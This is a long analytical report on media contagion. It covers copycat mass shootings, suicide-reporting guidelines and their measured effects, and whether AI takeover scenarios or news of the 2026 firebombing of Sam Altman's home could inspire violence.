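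As with the attackers who cited the Pittsburgh gunman, these cases are evidence of copycat acts but not of media contagion. They show, however, that influence can last much longer than the news coverage. Takeover scenarios also stay online for years, so a study that looked for an effect only in the weeks after publication could miss most of it.

### Fame as a reward

Some attackers have said that they wanted to be famous. Jetter and Walker quote a 2007 attacker who expected fame from his attack and a 2015 attacker who had noticed how much attention earlier killers received. Undark's *Media Coverage of Mass Shootings* (2018) quotes the criminologists Lankford and Eric Madfis, who write that many mass shooters have admitted to wanting fame and have contacted news organizations directly to get it. Someone who sends material to a newsroom before an attack is thinking about coverage, so such contact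 is stronger evidence than a resemblance between two crimes.

Fame-seekers are a minority of mass shooters, but they may be especially dangerous. *Towards a Functional Account of Mass-Shooting* (Meindl, Ivy and colleagues, 2025) cites research by Lankford in which fame-seekers killed an average of 7.2 people, compared with 3.0 for other mass shooters. They were also younger, with an average age of 20.4 compared with 34.5. The difference in deaths may be partly because police and reporters investigate the deadliest attacks most thoroughly, and so are more likely to discover that those attackers wanted fame.

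Meindl and colleagues use behavioural psychology to explain why violence can appeal to people seeking fame. Most ways of becoming famous take talent, years of practice and luck, but someone who strongly wants attention can learn from the news that violence brings it quickly and almost without fail.

Jetter and Walker doubt that fame is the main motive. If it were, they argue, attackers would avoid days when other events are sure to dominate the news, such as the Olympics or the Super Bowl. But shootings were no less common on those days. Terrorist attacks, by contrast, were less frequent during football World Cups.

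This is a weak test. The Olympics, Super Bowls and Academy Awards together took up about 125 days between 2006 and 2017. At the average rate, about eight mass shootings would have fallen on those days, and the number could easily have been three or 13 by chance. An attacker who wants to be remembered may also care little about one evening's news.

Jetter and Walker found that shootings were more likely after anniversaries of the deadliest past attacks, while murders in general did not rise with coverage of shootings. They take this as evidence that attackers copy a specific kind of act. The anniversary pattern could equally reflect a wish for fame, since attackers may want to be linked with a famous predecessor. Or some people may just choose a symbolic date for an attack they would have carried out anyway.

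### Leaving out names and pictures

Lankford and Madfis propose that news organizations leave out the names and pictures of mass shooters but report everything else. The campaigns No Notoriety and Don't Name Them ask for much the same. The aim is to remove the personal reward of fame while still telling the public what happened. Leaving out names and faces could also make it harder for admirers to adopt attackers as role models.

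The proposal differs from Jetter and Walker's advice, which is to report less on mass shootings altogether. Like the rules for covering terrorism, the proposal would do little to reduce any effect that depends on the total amount of coverage.

How closely newsrooms follow the rule is unclear. In 2018 Jetter and Walker wrote that the media had largely failed to report more cautiously on mass shootings, although they had changed how they covered suicide. They cite a survey in which journalists agreed that coverage had become "sensational" but most still strongly supported reporting on shootings. In Undark, Silva says that reports on the 2018 attack in Parkland, Florida, gave victims and survivors more prominence than usual. The National Center for Health Research's *Does Media Coverage Inspire Copy Cat Mass Shootings?* also says that major media had improved at focusing on victims in 2022.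 These are general impressions, and a report can give victims more space and still print the attacker's name in every paragraph. A count of how often each article names or pictures the attacker would be more useful.

None of these studies of shootings tests whether leaving out names reduces attacks. Towers and colleagues used only dates, while Fox and colleagues and Jetter and Walker measured the amount of coverage, not whether it named the attacker. In PsyPost's *New research reveals an alarming fact about copycat mass shooters*, Silva says the 2024 study directly supports withholding names, because copycats appear to depend almost entirely on media coverage of high-profile attackers, along with social media. The study supports the reasoning behind the rule, but it does not show what happens when newspapers leave out a name and social media users still spread it.

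Testing whether the rule reduces the number of attacks would take a very long time. Diouane and Silver's data include 123 public mass shootings from 2000 to September 2024, or about five a year. Suppose every American newsroom adopted the rule on the same day and it prevented one attack in ten. The expected drop, from five attacks a year to 4.5, would become statistically significant only with about 150 years of data before the change and another 150 after. If the rule prevented three in ten, about 15 years before and 15 after would be enough. The full effect would also be delayed, because copycats wait eight years on average and the best-known attackers are already famous.

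Researchers could instead measure earlier steps by checking whether attackers the press did not name attract fewer online searches, less fan material and fewer mentions in later attackers' writings. They would need to compare attacks with similar death tolls, because the deadliest attackers are likely to attract the most attention from both reporters and admirers.

### The case for naming

According to Route Fifty's *Mass Shootings in America Are Spreading Like a Disease* (2017), audiences are so interested in attackers' motives and personal details that they probably would not accept anonymity. This may well explain why editors hesitate to withhold names, but it is more a commercial problem than an argument for naming.

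There are better reasons to publish a name. If the attacker is still free, the public may need it to stay safe. A confirmed name can stop rumours that accuse the wrong person. It allows former colleagues, neighbours and victims of earlier violence to come forward. It also helps reporters find out whether police or schools ignored warnings, or how the attacker was able to buy a gun. Most of these reasons apply in the first days or during an investigation, and they do not require a newspaper to repeat the name in headlines or in every anniversary article.

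Full reporting also matters to researchers. *USA Today* used hundreds of media reports and police documents to build the dataset that Towers and colleagues analysed, because the FBI's records matched local police documents only 61% of the time. Researchers need accurate dates, places and numbers of victims, which newspapers can print without naming the attacker. To study motives or trace influence from one attack to another, they also need the attacker's name, which they can usually get from court or police records.

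Route Fifty describes a compromise suggested by *Mother Jones*: using the attacker's name as little as possible, limiting portrait photographs, and never publishing pictures that could make the attacker look impressive. The evidence that this would prevent attacks is indirect. But readers would lose very little information, and poses or photographs that the attacker prepared for the press are the part of the coverage that most clearly gives a fame-seeker what they wanted.

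## How reporting guidelines are written, followed and tested

Nobody has tested whether leaving out attackers' names prevents shootings, but researchers have studied guidelines for reporting on suicide since Austria introduced some in 1987. Guidelines can fail because journalists ignore them or because following them doesn't reduce deaths. Most of the research examines only whether journalists follow them. Anyone who needs support can call or text 988 in the United States and Canada, call 116 123 in the United Kingdom and Ireland, or contact a local crisis line.

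### Newspapers and the Vienna underground

Vienna's underground railway opened in 1978. Suicides on it rose sharply from 1984, and newspapers covered them dramatically. According to *Imitative suicide on the Viennese subway* (Sonneck, Etzersdorfer and Nagel-Kuess, 1994), a working group of the Austrian Association for Suicide Prevention responded by writing guidelines for the press and beginning talks with the media, which eventually agreed not to report on suicides. From mid-1987 newspapers printed short reports or none, and in 1988 they reported no suicides on the underground.

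*Strategies for Reducing Suicide at Railroads* (Belur, Sherry and colleagues, 2024) reports 19 suicides on the underground in the first half of 1987 and three in the second half, a fall of 84%. Sonneck and colleagues put the decrease at 75% and report that it lasted five years. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference between the two half-years, because 22 deaths would split this unevenly less than once in 1,000 times if the underlying rate had stayed the same.

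That calculation treats mid-1987 as a randomly chosen date, but the association acted after several years of rising numbers, and an exceptionally bad half-year is often followed by a better one even without intervention. This could explain some of the drop from 19, but not easily five years at the lower level. The whole wave from 1984 to 1987 may also have been a cluster that was about to end, which is harder to rule out. A similar railway where reporting did not change would make a useful comparison. But the systematic review *Interventions to reduce suicides at suicide hotspots* found no evidence on reporting guidance for a single site except from Vienna.

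The effect on the city as a whole is less clear. WHO credits the guidelines with a 20% decrease in Vienna's overall suicide rate. Sixteen fewer underground deaths in half a year would be 32 in a year. That would be a 20% decrease if Vienna had 160 suicides a year, but the city had about 1.5 million people and far more suicides than that, so most of the decrease must have involved other methods. Perhaps newspapers had become more careful about all suicides. But Austria's national suicide rate also began a long decline in 1987, probably for many reasons. Sonneck surveyed the suicide reports in Austria's two largest daily newspapers in *Subway-Suicide in Vienna (1980-1990)* and concluded that any influence they had was substantial only for particular methods. If that is right, the guidelines could explain the change on the underground but not most of the 20%.

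Niederkrotenthaler and Sonneck later analysed suicides across the whole country and estimated 81 fewer a year after the guidelines (interval 13 to 149), or about 4% of Austria's roughly 2,000 a year at the time. As Belur and colleagues also note, the reduction was clearest where the cooperating newspapers had the most readers. This is the best evidence from Austria, because there is no obvious reason for a general decline in suicides to follow newspaper circulation.

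Viennese newspapers almost stopped reporting suicides on the underground. The case is therefore better evidence for reducing coverage than for the careful reporting that most later guidelines recommend.

### What WHO recommends

WHO published its first guidelines for journalists in 2000. The current version, a joint project with the International Association for Suicide Prevention from 2023, contains 14 recommendations. Suicide researchers and prevention specialists led the work, and more than 70 people, including a few journalists, reviewed it.

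Four of them are about what to leave out: the method, the location, the details of any suicide note, and photographs, recordings or links. Detail about a method can help it spread, so if editors decide they must mention the method, WHO advises them to do so only once, in general terms and in the middle of the story. WHO also warns that vulnerable readers may remember a picture long afterwards, during a crisis of their own.

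Another five concern tone and prominence. Journalists should not lead with a suicide or keep returning to it, use sensational headlines, romanticize suicide or make it seem normal, or blame it on a single cause. They should take particular care when a celebrity has died. The advice about causes is meant to stop readers from identifying too closely with the person who died, as someone whose relationship has just ended might if a report blames a suicide on a break-up.

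WHO also recommends that reports include where to find help, accurate facts about suicide, and stories of people who coped. It advises naming only a few helplines, because a long list can overwhelm readers. It cautions that articles contrasting myths with facts can backfire, because people tend to remember the myths, and that a survivor who seems heroic can make recovery look out of reach. It also warns against flooding a community with helpful stories.

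The last two recommendations cover interviews and newsroom staff. Reporters should be careful when interviewing bereaved families or people who have been suicidal, and should never interview a child who has lost a parent to suicide. Editors should recognize that this work can affect their staff.

### What Samaritans added in 2026

Samaritans' *Media Guidelines for Reporting Suicide* (2026) gives journalists in the United Kingdom and Ireland much of the same advice, with more on how news now reaches people. The charity advises editors to think carefully before promoting a suicide story through push notifications. A notification appears even on the phones of people who would choose not to open the article. Samaritans also recommends closing comment sections, where people may romanticize a death, speculate about its cause or describe their own attempts. It suggests trigger warnings so that vulnerable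 readers can decide whether to continue.

The guidelines have a separate section on inquests. A coroner needs to hear exactly how someone died, and paramedics and police officers may describe it in graphic detail, but newspaper readers do not need this information. Duncan and Luce, in *Using the Responsible Suicide Reporting Model to increase adherence to global media*, examined 159 British news stories from 2018 and 2019. Of these, 41.5% covered inquests or other legal proceedings. Excessive detail appeared in 41% of those legal stories, compared with 18% of stories that first reported a death.

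When a young person has died, Samaritans asks editors to avoid photo galleries and repeated photographs. It also warns against illustrating a new death with pictures of people who died earlier, because this can suggest a link that nobody has established. Even a story about someone who survived can encourage imitation if it mentions the method or place. The charity recommends looking at statistics for three or more years, since a single year may depart from the trend.

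The guidelines contain a small statistical error. They describe the excess suicides in the United States after the actor's death in 2014 as an increase over the same months of the previous year, but the excess was relative to a forecast.

RTHK's *Suicide reporting guidelines expanded for social media* (2026) reports that the University of Hong Kong's suicide research centre extended its suicide reporting recommendations to social media in September, with young people particularly in mind.

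### Which rules journalists follow

*Impact of Media Guidelines on Suicide-Related Reporting Quality and Suicides* (Scotti Requena, Arya and colleagues, 2026) pooled 15 studies from 11 countries. Fourteen of the studies measured how well reports followed the guidelines before and after their release. The results are risk ratios, and a ratio above 1 means that a larger share of articles followed the rule after the release. For example, if 45 of every 100 articles left out the suicide method before the guidelines and 60 did so afterwards, the ratio would be 60/45, or 1.33.

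| Recommendation | Studies | Risk ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Leave out** | | | |
| Method | 12 | 1.33 | 1.15 to 1.53 |
| Location | 7 | 1.12 | 0.90 to 1.38 |
| Photographs, recordings and links | 11 | 0.99 | 0.94 to 1.04 |
| Details of suicide notes | 6 | 0.96 | 0.93 to 1.00 |
| **Tone and prominence** | | | |
| No top placement or undue repetition | 6 | 0.98 | 0.78 to 1.12 |
| No sensational or normalizing language | 11 | 1.12 | 0.98 to 1.29 |
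| No single cause | 10 | 1.16 | 1.02 to 1.33 |
| No sensational headlines | 12 | 1.06 | 0.99 to 1.13 |
| Caution about celebrities | 5 | 1.79 | 0.82 to 3.91 |
| **Add** | | | |
| Where to find help | 8 | 3.48 | 0.92 to 13.10 |
| Accurate facts about suicide | 13 | 1.56 | 1.30 to 1.88 |
| Stories of coping | 7 | 2.04 | 0.83 to 5.03 |
| **Care for people** | | | |
| Caution in interviews | 5 | 1.03 | 1.00 to 1.06 |

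None of the studies assessed the remaining recommendation, on journalists' own wellbeing.

Only three rules show a clear improvement: leaving out the method, giving accurate facts and avoiding single causes. The evidence for the last is weakest, because its interval barely excludes 1 and, with 13 outcomes, one such result could easily be due to chance. The results for method and accurate facts are strong enough that they are unlikely to be due to chance. Small studies also gave noticeably different results from large ones, which is a possible sign of publication bias.

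The ratio for information about help is the largest in the table, but its interval runs from a slight decline to a thirteenfold increase. The interval for photographs is narrow, so the average change was probably close to zero, though individual studies differed widely. Reporting on suicide notes may have had little room to improve. If 95% of articles already left the notes out, perfect compliance would raise the ratio only to 1.05.

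The most troubling result is that the studies found no sign that editors gave suicides less prominence after guidelines appeared, even though heavy coverage seems especially likely to prompt imitation. Part of the reason may be that moving a story to an inside page could lose readers, whereas an editor can delete a sentence about the method and still have a front-page story. HoldtheFrontPage's *‘Don’t splash on suicides’, mental health charity urges editors* reports that when Samaritans asked editors to keep suicides off the front page, Britain's main press regulator, the Independent Press Standards Organisation (IPSO), circulated the advice but made clear that editors decide where stories go.

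### What before-and-after studies can show

All these studies compare reports from before and after guidelines were released, but journalism also changes for many other reasons. One South Korean study compared the first half of 2004 with the first half of 2013, and an Indian study compared 2016 with 2023. Improvements over such long periods may reflect changing attitudes to mental illness, new editors or the move to online news. Studies that measured reports soon after the release partly avoid this problem, but they cannot show whether the improvement lasted. In the pooled data, improvements in factual accuracy and in leaving out locations seemed larger when researchers measured them without a gap after the release, so some of the effect may fade.

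*Investigating the impact of parallel media engagement initiatives on suicide reporting* examines 150 articles from a leading Canadian broadsheet and 150 from a leading Israeli tabloid, during campaigns to improve reporting in both countries. Both newspapers improved on most measures, but comparing them can't show whether the campaigns were the cause, because both countries had one. Over the whole period, 65% of the Israeli articles mentioned the means of suicide, compared with 25% of the Canadian ones. This gap may have more to do with the kind of newspaper than with the country or its campaign.

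For suicides themselves, Scotti Requena and colleagues found a pooled rate ratio of 0.97, with an interval from 0.84 to 1.11, which is compatible with a 16% decrease, no effect or an 11% increase. Only three studies contributed, one from Austria and two from Canada that both used deaths in Ontario.

The pooled ratio also compares suicide rates before and after each set of guidelines, whereas the original studies adjusted for longer trends. The Austrian comparison sets 1970 to 1987 against 1987 to 2005, so it includes any decline unrelated to newspapers. The more recent Canadian study, *Changes in Media Reporting Quality and Suicides Following National Media Engagement* (Sinyor, Ekstein and colleagues, 2024), compares 2010 to 2018 with 2019 to 2021, and most of the second period fell during the COVID-19 pandemic.

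Even the effect of a successful guideline would be hard to detect in annual figures. Suppose three celebrities die by suicide in a year, and each time suicides are 13% above normal for four weeks. The extra deaths would make up about 3% of the year's total, so a guideline that prevented every one of them would lower the ratio only to 0.97. The pooled estimate is also 0.97, but its interval is too wide for the match to mean much. Comparing the weeks after well-reported and badly reported deaths would be more informative, as would comparing regions whose newspapers did and did not cooperate, as the Austrian researchers did.

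Scotti Requena and colleagues conclude that guidelines are unlikely to do harm. This is reasonable, since it is hard to see how leaving out a method could cause deaths, but an interval that reaches 1.11 does not establish it. Several of the team conducted studies included in the review, and two led work on versions of the WHO guidelines.

### Why Austria and Australia did better than Canada

Austria had the largest fall in suicides in the meta-analysis. Australian journalists began to follow some rules more often, such as caution about celebrities, while journalists elsewhere did not. Canada's results were weaker. Scotti Requena and colleagues think cooperation with journalists explains much of the difference.

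Australian media professionals helped develop their country's guidelines and keep them up to date. A national project called Mindframe then visited newsrooms to brief staff, answer questions and offer further support. The people who wrote Austria's guidelines distributed them repeatedly, and the benefits were greatest in regions where they worked closely with the press. Some Canadian journalists opposed the guidelines, and results for Canada as a whole were worse than for Ontario.

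The explanation is plausible, but the meta-analysis could not test it. Many of the original studies did not report whether any training took place, so the team could not compare guidelines with and without it. Canada also complicates the explanation, because journalists there worked with mental health experts to write another guide, *Mindset* (Whitley and Careau, 2025, *Good News?*). Newsrooms and journalism schools across the country received it, and suicide prevention experts ran educational activities alongside it. However, the two Canadian studies of suicides evaluated different guidelines.

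Duncan and Luce give several reasons why reporters do not use guidelines. Some have never heard of them, others are reluctant to look at them, and many face tight deadlines in newsrooms with fewer staff. They therefore propose building the advice into the questions reporters already ask, such as who, what, where and why. For example, "why" should prompt a reporter to check whether the story blames a single cause. Duncan and Luce based this model on published stories and did not test whether reporters who used it wrote better ones.

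### How researchers score a report

Most studies record only whether an article follows each rule. This is quick, but it counts a passing mention of a suicide method the same as a detailed description. Sorensen, Lien and colleagues (2022) developed a scale with ten criteria in *The Tool for Evaluating Media Portrayals of Suicide (TEMPOS)*. On each criterion, a rater gives 2 points for full adherence, 1 for partial adherence and 0 for none, then converts the total into a percentage.

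Two people rated each of 220 American articles from June 2018 and agreed on 81% of the ratings. Some agreement happens by chance, so the team also calculated Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means raters agree no more often than they would by chance, and 1 means they always agree. The average here was 0.62, which researchers usually call substantial agreement. Raters agreed more often about concrete matters, such as details of a method, than about whether an article glamorized suicide.

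The average article scored 75%. Articles did best at avoiding glamorization, with a mean of 1.79 out of 2, and worst at including sources of help, with a mean of 0.96. Two celebrities had died three days apart that month, and coverage averaged 62% on the day of the first death and 80% on the day of the second. Critics had attacked the earlier reports between the two deaths, so public criticism may change newsroom practice within days, but the comparison involves only about 25 articles.

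A single score can hide the most important failure. An article that described a method in detail but followed the other nine rules would get 18 points out of 20, or 90%. Equal weights are useful for training, where an editor wants to know which rules staff forget, but less useful for estimating danger, because the evidence for some rules is much stronger than for others. Sorensen and colleagues showed that raters can apply the scale consistently, but did not test whether low scores predict more suicides.

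They also wrongly describe TEMPOS as filling a gap where no standardized tool existed. Researchers had already published PRINTQUAL in 2014 and the Risk of Imitative Suicide Scale in 2015. None of the studies in the 2026 meta-analysis reported using any such tool, which makes their results harder to compare, because studies from two countries can report the same improvement in "sensational language" while counting different words.

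### Voluntary advice, press codes and censorship

Most suicide guidelines are voluntary. Press codes are somewhat stronger, because a regulator can rule on complaints that a newspaper has broken them, but they cover less. Under the Editors' Code, which IPSO enforces in the United Kingdom, newspapers must take care with details of the method to prevent imitation. According to Duncan and Luce, most press codes concentrate on the method and contain little else about prevention. A newspaper can therefore comply with its code and still ignore much of Samaritans' advice. IPSO's *Relaunched Samaritans media guidelines can help journalists report suicide responsibly* describes how the regulator tries to narrow this gap with free training and round-the-clock advice before publication, though editors may disregard the advice.

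New Zealand restricts some suicide reporting by law. Duncan and Luce write that the use of guidelines is generally uneven, but that New Zealand and Australia are exceptions. Australia follows them well without the same legal controls, so compulsion does not seem necessary for good compliance.

The worry about censorship applies to suicide guidelines as well as to rules on terrorism coverage. Samaritans calls its guidelines advisory and says they are in no way meant to limit press freedom. This answers the legal objection, but voluntary agreements can also keep information from the public. In Vienna, they led the press to stop almost all coverage of one kind of death. *Suicide epidemics*, a study of newly emerging methods, describes the Austrian guidelines as "banning" newspapers from reporting suicide methods, although the press had agreed to them.

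Most modern guidelines allow journalists to report suicides. Psychiatric News' *Experts Advise Media on Responsible Suicide Reporting* describes American recommendations that a report of a death by suicide should state the cause. Herbert Hendin, a psychiatrist who helped to present them, argued that omitting it would make the report incomplete, just as omitting cancer or heart disease would. Journalists can also investigate failures in mental health care, question official statistics and report what an inquest decided without describing how the person died.

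The rule about locations creates a more serious conflict. Belur and colleagues found strong support for physical barriers to prevent railway suicides, and local newspapers can press the authorities to build them. If editors never named the site of a death, readers could not ask why it was still unprotected. WHO's advice makes no explicit exception for such stories, but its purpose is to avoid advertising a place to people at risk. An article about a delayed barrier can name the site once and focus on who is responsible for the delay, without a photograph or an account of any death there.

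## Whether AI takeover stories lead people to violence

Guidelines on reporting suicide are based on the assumption that a reader could do what the person in the report did, but no reader can do what the AI Agent-4 does in *AI 2027*. If a takeover story led someone to violence, it would have to do so through persuasion or despair. It might convince readers that catastrophe is close and that force is justified to prevent it, or leave them feeling they have nothing left to lose.

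News of an attack on an AI company differs from a takeover story because it shows a person doing something that others could repeat. Some people might then imitate the attacker out of admiration or a wish for fame, as may happen after terrorist attacks and shootings.

For a story to persuade a reader to commit violence, the reader has to believe that AI is likely to kill everyone, that this will happen soon, that particular people are responsible, that lawful means cannot stop them, that violence can, and that it is the reader's job to use it. *AI 2027* makes a detailed case that such a disaster could come soon, and its fictional company, OpenBrain, resembles real ones closely enough to suggest who would be responsible. It offers much less support for the other beliefs. In the story, a leak to the press and a committee's decision make it possible to slow down, and no one attacks the company.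 China also has a stolen copy of one of the systems, so stopping one American company would not stop the race. A desperate reader might ignore all this, but the story does not present violence as a solution.

Despair could also lead a reader to self-harm. Anyone who feels this way can call or text 988 in the United States and Canada, call 116 123 in the United Kingdom and Ireland, or contact a local crisis line.

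### The attack in San Francisco

At about 4 a.m. on 10 April 2026, someone threw an incendiary device at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. It set a gate on fire but injured nobody. Lozano and Oyekanmi (2026) report in *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* that the suspect, a 20-year-old Texas man, went to OpenAI's headquarters less than an hour later and allegedly threatened to burn it down. Police arrested him that day.

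He was carrying a document that, according to the federal complaint, opposed AI and the executives of several AI companies and discussed "our impending extinction". Officials say it also threatened Altman and presented the author's crime as an example to others. If so, the author wanted people to copy the attack, whatever had first led him to plan it.

California prosecutors charged the man with two counts of attempted murder and with attempted arson, according to the San Mateo Daily Journal's *Attorney for suspect in attack at Sam Altman's home*. He also faces federal charges over an unregistered firearm and the destruction of property with explosives. He pleaded not guilty in the state case in May. His public defender blamed "a mental health crisis and not any desire to harm" (The Washington Times, 2026) and said the man had publicly advocated peaceful measures against the dangers of AI.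 An FBI official called the attack planned and targeted. Both descriptions could be accurate, since a person can make plans during a crisis.

In June, police were trying to identify a young woman who had phoned the man's hotel to request a late checkout. They thought she might be a co-conspirator (Maxwell, 2026, *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*). On 8 July a judge set a date for a preliminary hearing, and new details about the man's mental health emerged in court (Rodríguez, 2026, *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home*). The case had not yet reached trial, so the prosecution's account remained an allegation.

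Altman also worried about imitation. Hours after the attack he published a photograph of his husband and their toddler, in the hope that it "might dissuade the next person". Presumably he wanted anyone considering an attack to see a family rather than a symbol of the industry. The idea is reasonable, but research on contagion deals mainly with identification with the person who acts, and contains little about whether sympathy for the target prevents violence.

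### Extinction, jobs and data centers

Four days before the San Francisco attack, someone fired shots into the home of an Indianapolis city councilman who had supported a data center in his district. A note under the doormat read "No Data Centers". CTC Sentinel (2026), a journal published by the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, discusses the two cases together and suggests that opposition to AI may be producing grievances and choices of target that don't fit familiar terrorist categories. It notes that no court had established the allegations in either case.

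The two cases have little in common beyond AI. A person can object to a data center because of its noise, water use or effect on electricity bills without having read a takeover story. Nothing in the note concerned extinction, so the Indianapolis shooting should not count as evidence that such stories cause violence.

Much of the threatening talk about AI also seems to concern data centers. The Soufan Center (2026), a security research organization, finds that most of the violent rhetoric it has surveyed threatens data centers, while activists often direct vitriolic campaigns at local officials. It also cites a prediction by the researcher Veilleux-Lepage that attackers may turn to these officials as technology executives improve their security. Officials who approve planning applications are easier to find than executives, and their decisions put data centers in people's towns.

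Jobs are another source of anger. In an earlier briefing, The Soufan Center (2025) reported that calls to destroy data centers before they destroyed people's livelihoods were among the most common themes in the discussions it monitored. It suggested that people's beliefs about AI's effect on employment may matter more than the actual effect. During protests in Nepal in 2025, demonstrators set fire to a data center in Kathmandu and disrupted internet access across the country. The data center was not used for AI, and the protests came amid anger over corruption, inequality and unemployment. Researchers who classified attacks by target alone could easily record the fire as anti-AI violence.

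Violence against technology is also much older than the current fear of extinction. *Anti-Technology Narratives That May Lead to Violence Spread Online* (2026), from GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, traces modern anti-technology extremism to an American bomber who argued that the industrial system was beyond human control. GNET distinguishes people whose whole aim is to destroy a technology or industrial society from extremist movements that have other aims but borrow complaints about technology. These movements include some anarchists, eco-extremists and eco-fascists. Their members may use a warning about AI to recruit people without believing it.

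Someone who attacks an AI company out of fear of extinction might share none of these wider aims. They might like most technology, and even welcome AI if they thought it was safe. Of the incidents described here, only the San Francisco attack has a reported connection with fear of extinction.

In *Will AI Concerns Become a New Source of Terrorism?*, an analysis for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, McCabe (2026) considers whether these fears could become a lasting motive for terrorism by comparing the record of anti-AI violence with the history of how new terrorist causes emerge. The comparison is useful because a handful of attacks with different motives does not amount to a cause. It would be more worrying if attackers shared writings and cited one another, as some who admired the Pittsburgh gunman did.

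### Warnings or sales talk

Critics of extinction warnings, including Tech Policy Press in its article on apocalyptic rhetoric, argue that people who expect a catastrophe will take greater risks to prevent it. After the attack, Altman also asked people to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics", while accepting that fear and anxiety about AI were justified. SFist (2026), a San Francisco news site, reports that he suggested another possible influence, a critical profile of him that *The New Yorker* had published earlier that week. The profile was journalism about a company and its leader, which is very different from a story about machines seizing power.

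Others blame the industry's own publicity. *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say* (Combs, 2026) reports the view that describing AI as both disruptive and inevitable can make people feel desperate. People who believe that AI will ruin their lives, and that no vote or protest can affect it, have less reason to rely on lawful methods.

These explanations are compatible. Warnings may persuade people that the outcome will be terrible, while sales talk persuades them that nobody can stop it. Holding both beliefs seems more dangerous than holding either alone. The "race" ending of *AI 2027* could encourage both, though the "slowdown" ending challenges the belief that nobody can stop it.

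GNET cites a survey study that found a "robust association" between fear of technology and support for political violence among American adults. This doesn't show that fear causes the support. People who distrust governments and companies may be more likely both to fear technology and to approve of violence, and people who already favour violence may look for frightening material that justifies it. Fear of technology is also much broader than fear of an AI takeover, and very few people who approve of violence in a survey ever commit any.

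Groups that warn about AI condemned the San Francisco attack. Anthony Aguirre, who leads the Future of Life Institute, said violence and intimidation "have no place in the conversation about the future of AI". PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of advanced AI, said the accused had no role in the organization. He had joined its online forum about two years earlier and posted about 34 messages. PauseAI said none explicitly called for violence, though one had been flagged as "ambiguous".

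These statements make the groups' position clear, but they do not rebut the claim that warnings can have violent effects their authors oppose. A better answer is that people need to hear about a danger if it is real, even if a few react badly. That justifies giving the warning, but not every way of wording it. A campaign group can also give frightened people something lawful to do and notice when a member's messages change. This plausibly prevents some violence, but 34 messages from one man cannot show whether the forum restrained him, encouraged him or made no difference.

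Almost none of the people who fear extinction are potential attackers, so treating them all as such would be useless for prevention. The Counter Extremism Project's *Anti-Tech Extremism and the Data Center Challenge* recommends that analysts look for a specific target, the ability to attack it and steps towards doing so, rather than opposition to AI alone. It also cautions against automatically treating hostile comments as plans and against dismissing them all as empty talk.

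### How to tell whether a story influenced someone

Investigators may well find that an attacker had read *AI 2027*. Mohiyeddini summarizes several signs of a copycat crime proposed by the criminologist Ray Surette. The crime should come after the story and share its theme and specific details from its scenes. The case for a copycat is stronger if the offender viewed the story repeatedly, or if the offender or someone else described its influence.

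Comparing the details of an attack with those of a takeover story reveals little, because the story contains no human attack to match. Comparing themes is hardly more useful, because someone who writes about human extinction could have taken the idea from any of hundreds of books, articles, films and public statements, including statements by the heads of AI companies. A reference to Agent-4, or to a decision that occurs only in *AI 2027*, would be much stronger evidence of which story the person had read, but it would not show that the story changed what the person did.

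Surette found that a minority of prisoners said they had tried a crime they had seen in the media, and they usually copied the technique. Copycat crime seems to be more common in property crime, where stories can provide usable instructions, than in violence that expresses anger or a state of mind. *AI 2027* contains no instructions for attacking a company, so someone looking for a technique would find little in it and more in a detailed news report of an attack.

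Surette's findings are some reassurance, but political violence may not follow the same pattern. People who attack for a cause often need a justification, which burglars do not, and some of them take it from texts. The findings are therefore better evidence against people imitating takeover stories than against people being persuaded by them.

Mohiyeddini adds that a person's existing state affects which stories they seek out. A man who is already terrified of AI will probably read more about it than his neighbours. If he later attacks a laboratory, his reading history will closely match his motive even if no story affected his decision. Mohiyeddini therefore tests for a dated change after someone encounters a story.

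The change could be a new idea or a marked increase in an old one. Suppose a woman has posted for two years about petitions and letters to politicians. In the week after she reads a takeover scenario, she starts writing that its fictional deadline has made lawful protest pointless, and she looks up where an executive lives. This would be fairly strong evidence that the scenario influenced her. If she had already been saying and doing the same things for months, the evidence would be weak, however often she quoted the story.

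Mohiyeddini developed this test for killings by mothers with psychosis and has not yet tried it on a set of real cases. Mohiyeddini suggests that its rules about evidence should also apply to violence driven by grievance, but that researchers would need a new definition of vulnerability, because a grievance is not an illness. A grievance story would also work differently, by making violence seem legitimate.

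The 2002 Texas trial shows what can happen without such rules. The only mental health expert the state called had worked as a consultant on a television series, and he described an episode of it that did not exist. In the supposed plot, a mother was acquitted by reason of insanity, so the episode seemed to explain both the killings and the defence. The first step should have been to check a broadcast schedule, which would have shown whether the defendant could have seen the episode.

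In the same case, an expert for the defence testified that the mother had perceived personal messages in two real feature films. The films did not depict the killings, and her documented delusions are enough to explain what she did. A story can thus become part of a disturbed person's thinking without shaping the act that follows.

In the San Francisco case, PauseAI says the accused was in its forum by about April 2024, a year before *AI 2027* came out, so that scenario cannot have started his interest in the dangers of AI. If he read it at all, he probably did so because he was already interested, although reading it could still have made his fears worse. Lozano and Oyekanmi's account of the complaint does not mention any particular scenario.

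The *New Yorker* profile came out in the week of the attack. Maxwell reports that the accused had checked into a San Francisco hotel by Monday 6 April, so the profile can hardly have prompted his trip from Texas. The Indianapolis shooting took place that same Monday, so it is also unlikely to have prompted the trip. The profile or the shooting could still have affected what he decided after he arrived. His messages from that week would be much better evidence of any such influence than the timing.

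Investigators would also need to compare what attackers had read with what similar people who never attacked anyone had read. If eight out of ten people who attacked AI companies had read a certain scenario, but so had seven out of ten similarly frightened people who never attacked anyone, this would be weak evidence that the scenario led to violence. Even a larger gap could arise because the most frightened people read the most.

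### Why counting attacks will not settle the question

Studies of suicide get around the uncertainty of individual cases by comparing large totals, but attacks on AI companies are far too rare for that. Suppose a takeover story really did raise the number of attacks, and researchers compared equal periods before and after its publication. If the ratio of the two rates is *r*, the number of attacks they would need in the earlier period is roughly:

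(1.96 + 0.84)² × (1 + 1/*r*) / (ln *r*)²

The value 1.96 comes from the usual two-sided test at the 5% level, and 0.84 gives the study an 80% chance of detecting the increase. For an increase of 13%, the average after celebrity suicides, *r* is 1.13 and the formula gives about 990.

| True increase in attacks | Attacks needed before | Attacks expected after |
|---|---|---|
| 13% | 990 | 1,120 |
| 50% | 80 | 120 |
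| 100% | 25 | 50 |
| 200% | 9 | 27 |

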